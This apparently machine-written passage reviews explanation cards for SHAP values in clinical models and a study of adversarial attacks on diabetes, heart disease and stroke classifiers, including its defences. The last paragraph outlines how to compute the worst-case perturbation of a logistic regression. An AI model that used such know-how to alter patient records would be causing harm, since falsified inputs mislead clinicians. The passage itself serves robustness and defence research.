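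A doctor looking at one patient needs something shorter than a study's readers do. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes a card that accompanies each explanation and states what the user may conclude from it. In one example, a doctor uses a heart disease model for a 43-year-old patient whose SHAP value for age is −0.22. The card plots the SHAP values for age of the 50 most similar patients, and two dotted lines show the smallest and largest change in the prediction when only age changes.

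If similar patients have very different SHAP values, the doctor knows not to infer much from this patient's value. A wide gap between the dotted lines means the plot doesn't show how the prediction depends on age. In one example, the SHAP values rise with age while the patient's predicted risk falls.

Günther and colleagues designed the cards to prevent misreading, not to detect tampering. A card could still show clinicians the no-attack baseline at the bedside, and it might expose a crude attack whose explanation is unlike those of similar patients. It would be much less useful against a careful attack, because altering a record also changes which patients count as similar, and an attacker who controls the model also controls what the card shows.

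### A study of diabetes, heart disease and stroke models

A 2026 study by Karikari covers almost the same subject as the model report. It attacks a random forest that predicts diabetes and two logistic regressions, one for heart disease and one for stroke, and examines the effect on their SHAP explanations. It also tests two defences: adversarial training, which adds attacked records to the training data, and winsorisation, which caps extreme values before they reach the model.

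| Item in the model report | What the study's abstract gives |
|---|---|
| Goal | Change the prediction, with the altered explanation as a consequence |
| Limits | Clinically plausible constraints, but no values |
| Search | HopSkipJump for the random forest, a step-by-step search for the other two |
| No-attack baseline | None |
| Scores | A change in the most important feature, illustrated for diabetes |
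| Patients, failures and uncertainty | No figures |

The plausibility constraints are a strength, since many attacks ignore plausibility. The study reports that successful attacks relied on inputs that were easy to change rather than on those with the highest overall importance in the model. This is useful for deciding which measurements to protect, although the constraints themselves make some inputs easier to change than others.

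The evidence about explanations is harder to use. These attacks change the prediction, so the SHAP attributions must change too. In a logistic regression with independent inputs, each attribution in log-odds depends only on that input's own value, so the explanation correctly describes the altered record. The false record misleads the clinician without a separate attack on the explanation. For the random forest, a new top feature could also come from near-ties between attributions, which a comparison with random noise would reveal.

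Karikari reports that adversarial training stopped every tested attack on all three models, while winsorisation failed against the many small changes used to attack the random forest. The first result could mean that the retrained models are robust or that the search for attacks was weak, depending on whether the search started afresh against those models and how extensive the search was.

For the two logistic regressions, if each input has its own fixed range, anyone with the coefficients and ranges can calculate without a search whether any attack could change a patient's prediction. The attacker's best move is to push every input to whichever end of its range helps most. Adding up the effects gives the largest possible change in the score.
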